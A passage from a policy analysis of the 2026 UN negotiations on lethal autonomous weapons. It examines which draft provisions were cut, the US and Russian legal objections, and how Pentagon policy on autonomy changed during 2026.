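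The worry about individual components seems somewhat overstated. The adopted wording requires that the combination be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, and that its parts be operating together. A weather station that might one day send data to a battery meets neither condition. The worry about networks is harder to answer. A defence ministry could review the drone, the classification software and the missile separately, find each of them lawful, and never review the combination that chooses a target. Sari himself does not think a wide definition is necessarily a flaw. In den Bosch was already defending the phrase on the first day of the session, so it was not one of the changes made on the last night.

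### The paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer

Most of the prohibitions concern the use of a weapon, but one paragraph also asked states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. In the December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS, a second sentence exempted the smallest quantity necessary for training and for developing countermeasures. According to India, that exemption was no longer in the text by the last week of talks.

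This gave even governments that liked the paragraph's aim a reason to object. According to the UN transcript of Wednesday morning, France and Sweden wanted to be sure it would not obstruct research on protection against such weapons. South Korea wanted an exception for small quantities, as in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, or else a weaker verb than "shall". Canada supported South Korea. India said that prohibitions under IHL generally cover use, but it was willing to work on the paragraph if the old second sentence, or something like it, came back.

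Turkey, Israel and Russia wanted the whole paragraph deleted. Turkey argued that IHL governs how parties use weapons in armed conflict, and that bans on making or owning them exist only in treaties negotiated for the purpose, such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. It objected to creating such a ban through a non-binding text, and to the consequences for defence planning and industry. Israel thought that manufacture and stockpiling were outside the CCW's purpose. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers weakens that point, because it bans transferring those weapons as well as using them.

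Russia argued instead that a separate rule against producing unlawful weapons would contradict the paragraph on reviews. States already have to review new weapons, it said, and a weapon that fails its review should never reach production, so a separate rule would imply that states might build such weapons anyway. Austria and Norway replied that the two paragraphs worked together, with one requiring states to determine whether a weapon is lawful and the other prohibiting them from producing it if it is not.

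Austria and Norway have the stronger argument here. Article 36 requires a review, but it does not expressly ban making or selling an unlawful weapon. It also binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, which do not include Turkey, Israel, India or the United States. The complaint about the missing exception was more serious, but it had an obvious remedy in wording the group had provisionally accepted nine months earlier.

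In den Bosch nevertheless deleted the paragraph on Thursday for lack of a suitable verb, and told delegates it might become part of future negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not insist on restoring the paragraph.

Russia and others had asked for this deletion, and the paragraph was gone a day before the closed meeting. The US delegate commented on more than a dozen paragraphs on Wednesday morning without mentioning it. As a result, the elements no longer address a government that builds, stockpiles or sells weapons that cannot comply with the law, though they still restrict the use of such weapons.

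### The clause on design and development

In December 2025, another clause provided that states "must" take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in the design, development and use of LAWS. By August, "must" had become "should", and In den Bosch had moved the clause to the end so that it clearly covered everything before it.

Design matters more for these weapons than for a rifle, because a commander can limit the area and duration of an attack, or switch the weapon off, only if the engineers have built in a way to do so. If the software cannot restrict attacks to certain types of target, nobody can add that ability during a battle. Brazil called the clause extremely important on Wednesday for roughly this reason, and Belgium wanted to strengthen it.

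Three governments asked to delete it that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia thought it duplicated the paragraph on legal reviews, which already covered development. The United States said that it was unclear what states should do, and that the words "should be taken into account" could dilute the legal duties listed earlier. Israel said that some elements restated binding law while others were practical advice, and that not all of them made sense at every stage. It questioned, for example, why someone firing a weapon should have to take the provisions on legal reviews into account.

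The United States has a good point about dilution. If a text provides that states must not attack civilians, and then that they should take this into account when they use a weapon, a hostile reader could conclude that the duty is optional. But this calls for better wording, such as Norway's proposal that the elements "are to be taken into consideration as applicable". Belgium was also open to a caveat separating the duties of each phase. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates disliked the open-ended reference to "other possible measures", which In den Bosch had copied from the group's mandate, and Brazil was willing to consider their concern.

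On Thursday In den Bosch kept the design clause and adjusted it to show what it did not cover. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains no references to design and development. The paragraph numbering supports this. By Friday evening, two paragraphs had been removed or merged with others. One came before the paragraph on legal reviews, since that paragraph had moved up by one. The other was most likely the design clause, which was the last of Thursday's elements.

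The loss of the design clause also undid part of a bargain. India had argued on Wednesday that the manufacture paragraph could be dropped because the design clause covered much of the same concern. The manufacture paragraph was removed on Thursday and the design clause by the end of the session, so a government that had accepted India's reasoning ended up with neither. The text still partly covers the earlier stages of a weapon's life. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the elements include measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle, and legal reviews necessarily take place before use.

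### What survived

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. This is probably the most important statement kept from the draft. The United States had long denied that the law requires them and could have blocked the report over this statement, but it did not.

Turkey's statement on Friday referred to "control and human judgment", which the United Kingdom had described on Monday as the wording of the rolling text, according to the United Nations transcript. In that order, "human" applies only to "judgment". The British delegate explained that people exercise judgement, while states put in place measures to control their systems. Control could then include a technical limit, such as software that stops a drone from leaving a certain area, as well as a person watching a screen. Campaigners who write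 "human control" are using a somewhat stronger phrase than the text does.

At least part of a list of measures for exercising control and judgement also survived. On Friday evening, one measure still dealt with changes to a weapon's mission parameters, the limits that people set before launch. Turkey understood it to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised. The ICRC had asked delegates in August to keep the list's level of detail, but they lost at least one important detail if the Post is right about the human check on targets.

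The prohibitions kept their main content, though their wording seems to have changed. On Wednesday several of them used "it is prohibited". Russia asked for "must not" instead, and the United States suggested the same for at least one paragraph. Norway answered that the two expressions mean the same thing but that "prohibited" better shows the two-tier structure. Turkey's statement on Friday listed paragraphs 31 and 32, where the first two prohibitions had been, among those that used "must", so Russia probably got its wording there. The change makes little practical difference, since both wordings forbid the same conduct.

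It is less clear what happened to the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. On Wednesday, the United States had called it unclear and duplicative, and Israel wanted to remove the word "anticipated" because the unexpected often happens in war. The first part of the text had one paragraph fewer on Friday evening than on Thursday, but the numbering does not show whether delegates removed this one or merged two others.

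The provision on legal reviews had become stronger since the winter, changing from "should" in the December 2025 text to "must" by the last week. The United States, Turkey, Israel and China all wanted to weaken it, but Turkey still included the paragraph in its list on Friday evening. In return, the text was qualified to say that each state acts according to its own obligations. The paragraph confirms an existing duty for parties to Additional Protocol I but, on Turkey's reading, creates no new duty for Turkey.

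In den Bosch also told the preparatory committee that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps a little of what the four deleted terms were meant to achieve. He had changed the wording on Thursday because understanding itself is hard to guarantee, so a weapon can meet the requirement even if the officer on duty does not understand it.

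### The caveats and the two recommendations

None of this binds states as a treaty would. The mandate's words "without prejudging its nature" left that question for later, and France and Portugal reminded the others on Thursday that they were not negotiating a treaty. States must already obey the elements that restate IHL, because of the Geneva Conventions or customary law, but the elements that go beyond existing law are advice.

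Delegations still argued over the verbs, partly because of customary international law. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If the parties to a major weapons treaty adopt a paragraph containing the word "must" without objection, a lawyer might later cite it as evidence of that belief. To prevent this, Turkey proposed a clause on Wednesday stating that the elements neither create nor alter any rights or obligations. In den Bosch said that changing the verbs and also adding a clause would be an unnecessary double precaution. Turkey therefore put on record on Friday, according to the United Nations transcript, that in accepting the paragraphs it was not acknowledging that they reflected settled customary rules.

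That protects Turkey, and other governments could make the same argument. A court or a military lawyer could still use the text as evidence of how governments understood a rule in 2026, but would have to take into account that at least one of them had expressly refused to treat "must" as proof of customary law.

The other reason is that diplomats reuse agreed language, as several did in Wednesday's debate. The United States offered a guiding principle from 2019 in place of the new paragraph on legal reviews, saying that the group had negotiated it carefully and that using it would save time. Russia wanted to insert a whole passage on risks from the 2019 report. Sweden defended "must" by pointing out that the group had accepted it in 2019 and again in 2023. Delegations more easily accept words that once had consensus, and a delegation that opposes them has to explain what has changed.

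Deleting terms from a non-binding text repeals nothing, but it puts their supporters at a disadvantage later. Ireland said that the terms on predictability had to be there "so that our successors can carry them forward". Without them, supporters have to start from a proposal that the group has already failed to accept. They can still try, since the same four terms were missing in December and restored in June, which shows that deletion from one version has not always been final.

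The report ends with two recommendations to the Review Conference, which In den Bosch read out to the preparatory committee. The first was that the parties consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Turkey said it could not join consensus without the qualifiers in this recommendation. Endorsement would give the elements the approval of the convention's highest meeting, but the caveat would leave every government free to reopen any of them.

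The second recommendation was that the conference decide by consensus on "possible modalities" of the group's future work. It contains no call for negotiations and no deadline, and it repeats the consensus rule, which gives each party a veto. Austria and Russia could both cite it, though they wanted different things. In the United Nations transcript, Austria told the committee that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing and that the elements should now be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia hoped the conference would endorse the report and renew the expert group as a forum for discussion.

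## The legal case the United States and Russia made against the draft

Neither government argued that autonomous weapons fall outside the law. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, because it thinks IHL already governs how states fight, and that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. Their general argument has three steps:

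1. IHL already covers autonomous weapons.
2. The group's text should therefore restate IHL without adding duties to it.
3. A restatement that gets the law wrong does harm, so delegates should correct or delete every inaccurate sentence.

All the governments in the talks accept that IHL applies to these weapons. The rule against attacking civilians, for example, covers an autonomous drone just as it covers a rifle. But that doesn't settle whether the existing rules are enough when nobody has chosen the particular target. In den Bosch said in a March Reuters story, carried by ThePrint, that some states wanted new rules to close gaps in accountability.

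Opponents reject the view that the text should add nothing to IHL. At the end of the March session, Belgium pointed to the CCW's preamble, which refers to codifying and progressively developing the law of armed conflict. According to the United Nations transcript, the Belgian delegate said the convention's aim was not "intellectual exchanges on IHL for the sake of the exercise itself". In September the ICRC cited the CCW's amended protocol on mines, in which one article restates general rules and the next four add restrictions specific to mines and booby traps.

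The United States and Russia have both joined that protocol, so they can hardly object in principle to CCW rules that go beyond general IHL. But they can answer that states negotiated the mines protocol as a treaty, and each government could decide whether to join. The expert group's paragraphs would be issued in the name of all 128 parties, without ratification.

Delegations largely agreed that misstating existing law does harm. Switzerland wanted a legally sound text, and Sweden preferred wording close to existing law. Much of Wednesday's debate was therefore about whether particular sentences misstated the law.

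### "Must" and "should"

The draft used "must" for duties that states already have and "should" for advice, so a misplaced "must" would present advice as law. The US delegate said on Wednesday morning, according to the United Nations transcript, that several paragraphs "either misstate IHL or exceed the scope of the CCW". Many of the alleged misstatements concerned the use of "must".

The paragraph on investigations required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents in which a LAWS may have violated IHL. Russia complained about interference in internal affairs. Pakistan answered that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that the paragraph left the choice of mechanism to each state. The United States later said the paragraph turned a good practice into an obligation, and asked for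 "should" instead. India, which also spoke after Pakistan, accepted the principle but thought the group was turning a best practice into a duty.

The duty to investigate suspected war crimes is well established, but it is less clear that the law requires a standing mechanism for every incident that *may* involve a violation. Such incidents could include a drone hitting the wrong truck because of a faulty sensor.

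China supported "should" in four paragraphs, on legal reviews, individual accountability, the prevention of violations, and investigations. It argued that the Geneva Conventions mostly use "must" for specific circumstances, not to define a state's responsibilities. This argument gives little support for "should", because the English text of the conventions usually states duties with "shall", the treaty verb that the draft mostly avoided.

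In den Bosch told the US delegate that he had difficulty changing "must" to "should" where a paragraph referred to applicable international law, since applying that law "is a must". Saying that states "should" do what the law already requires understates their obligations. Norway rejected "should" for legal reviews and individual accountability on these grounds, adding that the accountability paragraph was meant to prevent a gap as machines take over tasks from people.

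Ireland doubted that the group could agree on the verbs that week and wanted to leave them to future negotiations. It also observed that many of the paragraphs said to go beyond IHL already used "should". This answers part of the American complaint, because a recommendation can go further than the law without misstating it.

It does not answer the other part, about exceeding the scope of the CCW. The two paragraphs on bias, for instance, used only "should", but the United States still objected that they had no connection to IHL or to the use of LAWS. It proposed limiting the first to bias that may increase the risk of a weapon engaging civilians or civilian objects. That wording would cover a drone that mistakes civilian pickup trucks for military vehicles because its software was trained on too few pictures of civilian ones. It might not cover software that recognises enemy soldiers of one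 ethnic group more readily than those of another, if this put no civilians at risk. Norway was willing to mention the risk to civilians, but only as an example, because it thought bias mitigation had other purposes too.

States also disagreed about which law the text should refer to. The paragraph on human judgement and control mentioned "applicable international law, in particular IHL", and Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the broad wording because human rights law also applies. Turkey objected on Monday that IHL is the body of law that governs the conduct of hostilities, and Israel wanted the text to refer only to IHL. The United States accepted broader wording in at least one place, keeping "applicable international law, including IHL" in its own redraft of the paragraph on preventing violations.

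### Additional Protocol I

By the last week, the paragraph on legal reviews included wording from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I on the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of weapons. In den Bosch said several states had asked for this wording. Turkey, which like the United States is not a party to the protocol, wanted it removed.

The United States made almost the opposite objection. Its delegate complained that the draft went further than Article 36, which lists particular stages and covers only *new* weapons, whereas the draft required reviews "across the life cycle". A government that had declined to accept a duty by treaty would then have helped to adopt a document containing a broader version of it. The United States therefore asked for the word "new", opposed "must", and suggested using one of the group's 2019 guiding principles instead.

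Sweden, which also wanted "new", pointed out that this guiding principle contains the word "must". The United States had already agreed to the principle, so it apparently objected to "must" only when the word was attached to a wider duty.

The wider duty mainly concerned modified weapons. The draft required states to review a weapon again after any change with a "substantial impact". The United States wanted either to delete this requirement or to recommend a review only when a change could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or "substantially change" the circumstances in which its use was lawful. A longer-lasting battery would probably not meet that test, but an update that lets a ship's anti-missile gun fire at small boats would, because some small boats carry civilians such as fishermen.

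The American proposal is sensible because it ties the review to the question the review is supposed to answer. Brazil said it would study the proposal carefully, and Norway found it interesting. But New Zealand's criticism of the draft also applies here, since it may take a review to find out whether a change is substantial.

Ukraine tried to answer the treaty objection on Wednesday afternoon. According to the United Nations transcript, the Ukrainian delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some states inside it have none, so a paragraph on reviews would not impose Article 36 on anyone. This accurately describes what states do, but it doesn't show that states outside the protocol have a legal duty to conduct reviews, because a state may review its weapons simply because it thinks this prudent.

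Ukraine also called such reviews an emerging international standard, and said that adopting the paragraph "may contribute to the development of that standard". Ukraine meant this as a point in the paragraph's favour, but it was almost exactly what the states outside the protocol wanted to avoid. The draft already included the safeguard "in accordance with their obligations under international law", which Norway said was there because not every state had joined. On Thursday In den Bosch adjusted the paragraph further to reflect states' differing obligations. That change deals with the treaty itself, but it cannot stop someone from later citing the paragraph as a sign that the law is changing.

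### Violations by others

Another paragraph required states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law relating to LAWS by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. The United States said this misstated existing obligations, and that states "are not and should not be" obliged to prevent violations by other states or parties to a conflict.

Suppose two foreign armies are fighting in a third country, and one of them sends autonomous drones into a market. Read literally, the paragraph would require the third country to take "all appropriate steps" because the violation took place on its territory, even though it did not launch the drones and may have no means of stopping them. The word "appropriate" limits what could be expected of the third country, but it would still have the duty.

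This reflects an older dispute over the Geneva Conventions, which require their parties to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The ICRC reads this as also requiring them to use their influence over other warring parties, such as an ally that buys their weapons. The United States rejects that reading, so its lawyers had reason to look closely at any sentence about suppressing violations in general.

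Switzerland saw no problem, since the wording came from the amended mines protocol and other IHL sources. But the clause in the mines protocol covers only violations of that protocol, while the draft applied it to all of international law. France also saw this difference. It said that the phrase belonged to IHL, that obligations under other branches of law are worded differently, and that the paragraph should separate the two. Sweden also wanted "should" here because the paragraph went beyond existing IHL, although it had joined Brazil and other states in a statement calling the June text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

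The United States was therefore right that the paragraph needed work, but its redraft went too far. It dropped the reference to persons and territory, apparently limiting the paragraph to LAWS under a state's own jurisdiction. It also changed "must" to "should", which made the duty sound optional, although the Geneva Conventions already oblige states to suppress breaches, including those by their own soldiers. Canada suggested that states "take the measures necessary", which it said was closer to the language of the conventions and Additional Protocol I. It also asked whether the paragraph should refer only to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. This second change would have narrowed the law the paragraph covered without weakening the duty, though it would not have settled the question of violations by others.

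### The smaller American redrafts

Some of the American corrections were useful and required no concessions from the other side. One paragraph described IHL as applying regardless of the technology used. The United States pointed out that this isn't true of all IHL, because mines and incendiary weapons have their own rules, and only the rules on attacks apply regardless of the means. (In the transcript, the delegate cites Article 59 of Additional Protocol I, which is about undefended places. The intended reference was probably Article 49, which defines attacks.) In den Bosch removed the reference to technology the next day.

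The delegate also objected to the phrase "object of attack by LAWS", because people carry out attacks and a weapon is only the means. The United Kingdom called this a sensible clarification. It also liked an American change to the same paragraph that moved the words "protected as such" from civilian objects to civilians. A civilian object is protected by definition, but an individual civilian can lose protection, for example by taking up arms.

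Other redrafts affected the substance. The United States wanted to delete the second sentence of the paragraph on responsibility, calling it unclear. Pakistan valued that sentence because it extended states' responsibility across the life cycle and to the consequences of their decisions. On Monday, the United States had also proposed adding "with lethal force" to the definition, according to the United Nations transcript. It also said IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, which was related to its objection to the terms on predictability.

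The United States presented most of these changes on Wednesday in one long statement. New Zealand's delegate said the proposals made that morning were hard to follow, let alone react to. South Korea found the American comments helpful but asked to see them on the screen, and Norway could not judge one of them without the text. One delegate said the United States had put forward alternatives before, so not all of this was new. But a delegation that agreed with nine of the changes and opposed four would have struggled to sort them out just by listening.

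### Russia's case

Russia explained its general position most fully a week after the session, to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia considers international humanitarian law "fully applicable" to weapons that use artificial intelligence and sees no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want new rules, and there is a serious argument for doing so. IHL already prohibits using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a program aims it, so a new prohibition on such weapons would be redundant. A broader prohibition would also ban weapons that armies could use lawfully, and a government facing an enemy that has them would reasonably ask what it would gain by giving them up. The argument is weaker against rules that set conditions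 to make compliance more likely, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets.

Russia also claims that LAWS have humanitarian benefits. It told the committee that it already saw big advantages in these weapons, which could "significantly reduce the negative impact of their use" from the standpoint of IHL. The delegate gave no examples, but the usual argument is that a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because waiting another three seconds could be fatal. A machine can wait because it risks only its own destruction. It also doesn't get tired or want revenge for a friend, and with good sensors it may hit a military vehicle with a smaller warhead than a gunner would need.

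All of that could be true of some systems, and it would be a strong argument against banning every autonomous weapon. The draft did not propose such a ban, and a drone that complied with the law and reduced harm to civilians would have remained legal. The claim also depends on the machine working as its makers say, which testing would have to establish. Russia accepted testing in simulations, and on Wednesday it proposed wording on how to assess a system's performance.

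Other states shared a milder version of Russia's concern. India told the same committee that a future framework should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies. The African Group, which wanted a negotiating mandate, said on Monday that restrictions should not prevent states from lawfully acquiring what they need for their defence.

Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that each state should decide on its specific forms and methods. Armed forces do differ in their command structures and equipment, and a navy that defends ships against missiles needs a different arrangement from an army that sends drones into a town. IHL mostly specifies what states must achieve and leaves them to decide how to organise their forces to do so.

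"Control" could then mean almost anything. One government might require an officer to watch each attack, while another might accept a list of target types that a technician loaded six months earlier. Outsiders could still ask whether an attack was lawful, but they would have no common standard for judging whether anyone had controlled it. Austria warned the committee that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of the law.

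Russia had applied the same reasoning to the draft on Wednesday. It called the paragraph on investigations an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and said the word "must" was in essence a dictate. Austria, Switzerland and Pakistan answered that the paragraph left the details to each state. Another paragraph recommended guidance, instructions and training to support accountability and reduce the risk of unintended attacks. Russia wanted to change its "should" to "may" and add "on a voluntary basis" after it.

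### Where the two cases differed

That request went further than the American case. The United States wanted to turn alleged duties into advice, and Russia also wanted to turn some advice into a mere option. Russia objected to outsiders prescribing national arrangements at all, so a more accurate description of existing law might not have satisfied it.

The two also disagreed about legal reviews. China listed Russia among the states that wanted "should" there, but in the formal meeting that morning Russia accepted the main provision on reviews and spoke of "clear legal obligations" to conduct them. This is unsurprising, since Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I. Russia wanted to delete the separate provision on modified weapons because it thought the ordinary review already covered them. The United States offered a replacement for that provision, and later told the preparatory committee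 that when and how to review modifications was one of the subjects that needed more work.

The United States generally proposed more rewording than Russia and fewer deletions. On Wednesday it asked outright to remove one whole paragraph, on design and development, while Russia wanted to remove that paragraph and those on manufacture and investigations. In its statement to the preparatory committee, the United States was also more open to further drafting. It called for more detail on how IHL rules apply to LAWS and "what specific measures states should implement" to comply with them, whereas Russia repeated that it saw no case for new restrictions.

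Russia wanted to add one substantial passage from the group's 2019 report, and called the passage extremely important. Under it, states must consider risks such as civilian casualties, loss of control of the system and acquisition by terrorists when they design, develop, test and deploy these weapons. The group had already agreed to the passage by consensus, which was an advantage. But the passage applied the word "must" to design and development, while Russia was trying to delete the draft's clause on design and development as unnecessary.

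## Why Washington and Moscow ended up on the same side

Legal arguments don't fully explain why the United States and Russia cut the same text, because the two countries' arguments differed in places. France shared some of the American objections on Wednesday, but on Thursday it could accept the draft more or less as it was.

A day after the Washington Post's story, the East Asia Institute, a think tank in Seoul, published an analysis of the outcome. According to 谭's summary, the analysis attributed it to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI, combined with Russia's distrust of multilateral norms led by the West. It added that both countries are nuclear powers and permanent members of the UN Security Council, and so share a position in arms control. Two other explanations are that both armed forces want autonomous weapons, and that the consensus rule lets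 any large power get its way.

Shared status is a weak explanation, because China, France and the United Kingdom are also nuclear powers with permanent Security Council seats, and none of them acted like Russia. Status may help a government withstand pressure, but it doesn't determine what the government wants. Assessing the other explanations requires a closer look at each country's record.

### The Pentagon's own rules

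The United States has had written rules for its own autonomous weapons since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Pentagon's example of such a group, a particular formation of enemy tanks. The definition that the UN expert group adopted in September draws almost the same line as this existing American policy.

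The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. The Washington think tank CSIS explained this in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through an additional review by senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are. The update kept this approach. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw little change, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

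The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The wording is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. A crew defending a base against incoming rockets may have a few seconds to decide, while officers planning a raid may have days.

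American diplomats in Geneva therefore opposed some provisions that roughly matched parts of their own department's policy. 谭 reports, citing the Post, that several parts of the directive resemble provisions dropped from the UN text. The resemblance is weakest for the human check on targets, because judgement about when and where to use a weapon can be "appropriate" under the directive even if nobody looks at each target.

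### How American policy changed in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up the military's use of AI. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the risk analyst Kyle Volpi Hiebert quotes the memo's aim of "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers". In the memo, Hegseth also foresaw AI agents helping with "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

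According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. This is doubtful, because in June the president ordered an update of the directive that contains the requirement, and in late September IANS still described it as current policy.

The Pentagon then had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, whose models it used on its classified networks. Anthropic would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected these limits. Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department quickly signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use". Hiebert notes that Anthropic's refusal on weapons may have been temporary, as the company wanted to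 wait until its models could be relied on not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

The expert group's March session opened the following Monday, and that week the US delegation rejected the term "human control". In both disputes, Washington accepted the law as a limit but resisted any further limits, whether from a supplier or from other governments.

Human Rights Watch saw the break with Anthropic as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be right, but the dispute is weaker evidence than it looks, because a defence ministry could object to a supplier restricting what its armed forces may do even if it had no plans to do what the supplier prohibited.

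President Trump made that objection official policy on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they can grant temporary exceptions. The memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

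Ninety days from 5 June was 3 September, the day In den Bosch circulated his revised draft. The Pentagon had not released the new directive by late September, IANS reported, and it was apparently still not public in early December, so it is unclear whether the requirement for human judgement will survive.

American delegates were negotiating UN wording on human judgement while the Pentagon was rewriting its own directive on the same subject. They may have wanted to keep the UN text loose enough to fit whatever the Pentagon decided. This is only an inference from the dates, and the delegates may already have known what the new directive would contain.

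The June memorandum also suggests that Washington cares whether its weapons are reliable. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Three months later, if the Post is right, American diplomats helped remove the word "reliable" from the UN text. The administration seems to want the standard for its own forces but not as an international commitment. It can revise its own policy every year, but other governments could cite the UN wording against it for much longer.

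*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

### Distrust of international rules

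The American position seems to have begun hardening before March 2026, the approximate start implied by a diplomat who told Le Poidevin that it had hardened over six months. The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, and Russia voted against it. In December 2025 both voted against the next one. The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Bruun and colleagues. Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea also voted against.

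Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration in Washington is one likely reason for the American shift, along with greater international tension and objections to the text itself. The United States had reason to dislike the text, which asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". But the United States and Russia also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which 167 states supported. Its main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. A government worried only about treaty negotiations would have had little reason to vote against that.

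American support also disappeared at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. In Seoul in 2024, the United States was one of 60 countries that backed a non-binding "blueprint for action" that strongly emphasized human oversight, The Japan Times (2024) reported. At the next summit, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, according to Hiebert. The United States, Russia, China and Israel refused. Worries about new legal duties are unlikely to explain the American refusal, because the United States had accepted a similar non-binding document less than two years before.

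This is fairly good evidence for the first half of the East Asia Institute's explanation. But American opposition to a treaty is older than the current administration. The Biden administration also rejected a binding instrument in 2021, proposing a code of conduct instead, and in 2023 it led a political declaration on military AI. American objections to references to human control go back at least to 2019, during Trump's first term.

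The main change since 2025 is that Washington has often refused non-binding commitments too. Even now, distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States lobbied other governments over the draft and joined the consensus in September 2026.

### Russia's long refusal

Russia's position has hardly changed. Russia took part in the talks from the first informal meeting in 2014. In a working paper for the expert group's first session in November 2017, it argued that the main problem with the discussion was the lack of working examples of such weapons, and that they were not understood well enough to justify a preventive ban. In May 2023 a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control, but added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted in Hiebert). Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on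 autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

By September 2026 Russia was telling the preparatory committee that it already saw big advantages in these weapons. Over nine years it had gone from arguing that there was nothing to regulate yet to arguing that the weapons were useful and existing law covered them. Russia used both arguments to claim that no new law was needed, which suggests that it had settled on that position before choosing its arguments.

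The East Asia Institute's reference to Western-led norms fits some of the facts. Russia was excluded from the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The Japan Times counted Russia among the participants that refused to sign, but Russia was not invited, so it could not have been one of them. Russia could reasonably regard rules from a forum that excluded it as other countries' rules.

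That argument is weaker in Geneva, where Russia has a seat and a veto. Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the African Group all wanted stronger rules than Russia did, and none of them is part of the West. Russia's 2017 paper also came more than four years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the isolation that followed.

### Weapons in use and weapons on order

Military interest is the most obvious explanation, and there is now direct evidence of it for Russia. The V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in Ukraine in February 2025, circles until it finds something to attack. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence is not a neutral source on Russian weapons, but such a drone has a clear military use, because it can carry on when the enemy jams the radio signal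 a pilot would need to steer it.

With the V2U and the Veter, Russia has more to lose from restrictions than it did in 2017. Its refusal to accept them predates both weapons, so these weapons cannot have caused it, though they may well have made it firmer. A government can also oppose rules because of weapons it hopes to build later.

The American evidence is mostly about plans. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for the military's unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who would report directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, less than four weeks after the Geneva session, he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command's first working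 capability. The command's mission includes the rapid production of "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Despite the command's name, much of this concerns large numbers of cheap drones, and many of those have a human pilot, so they would not be LAWS under the definition adopted in Geneva. Just Security believes the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

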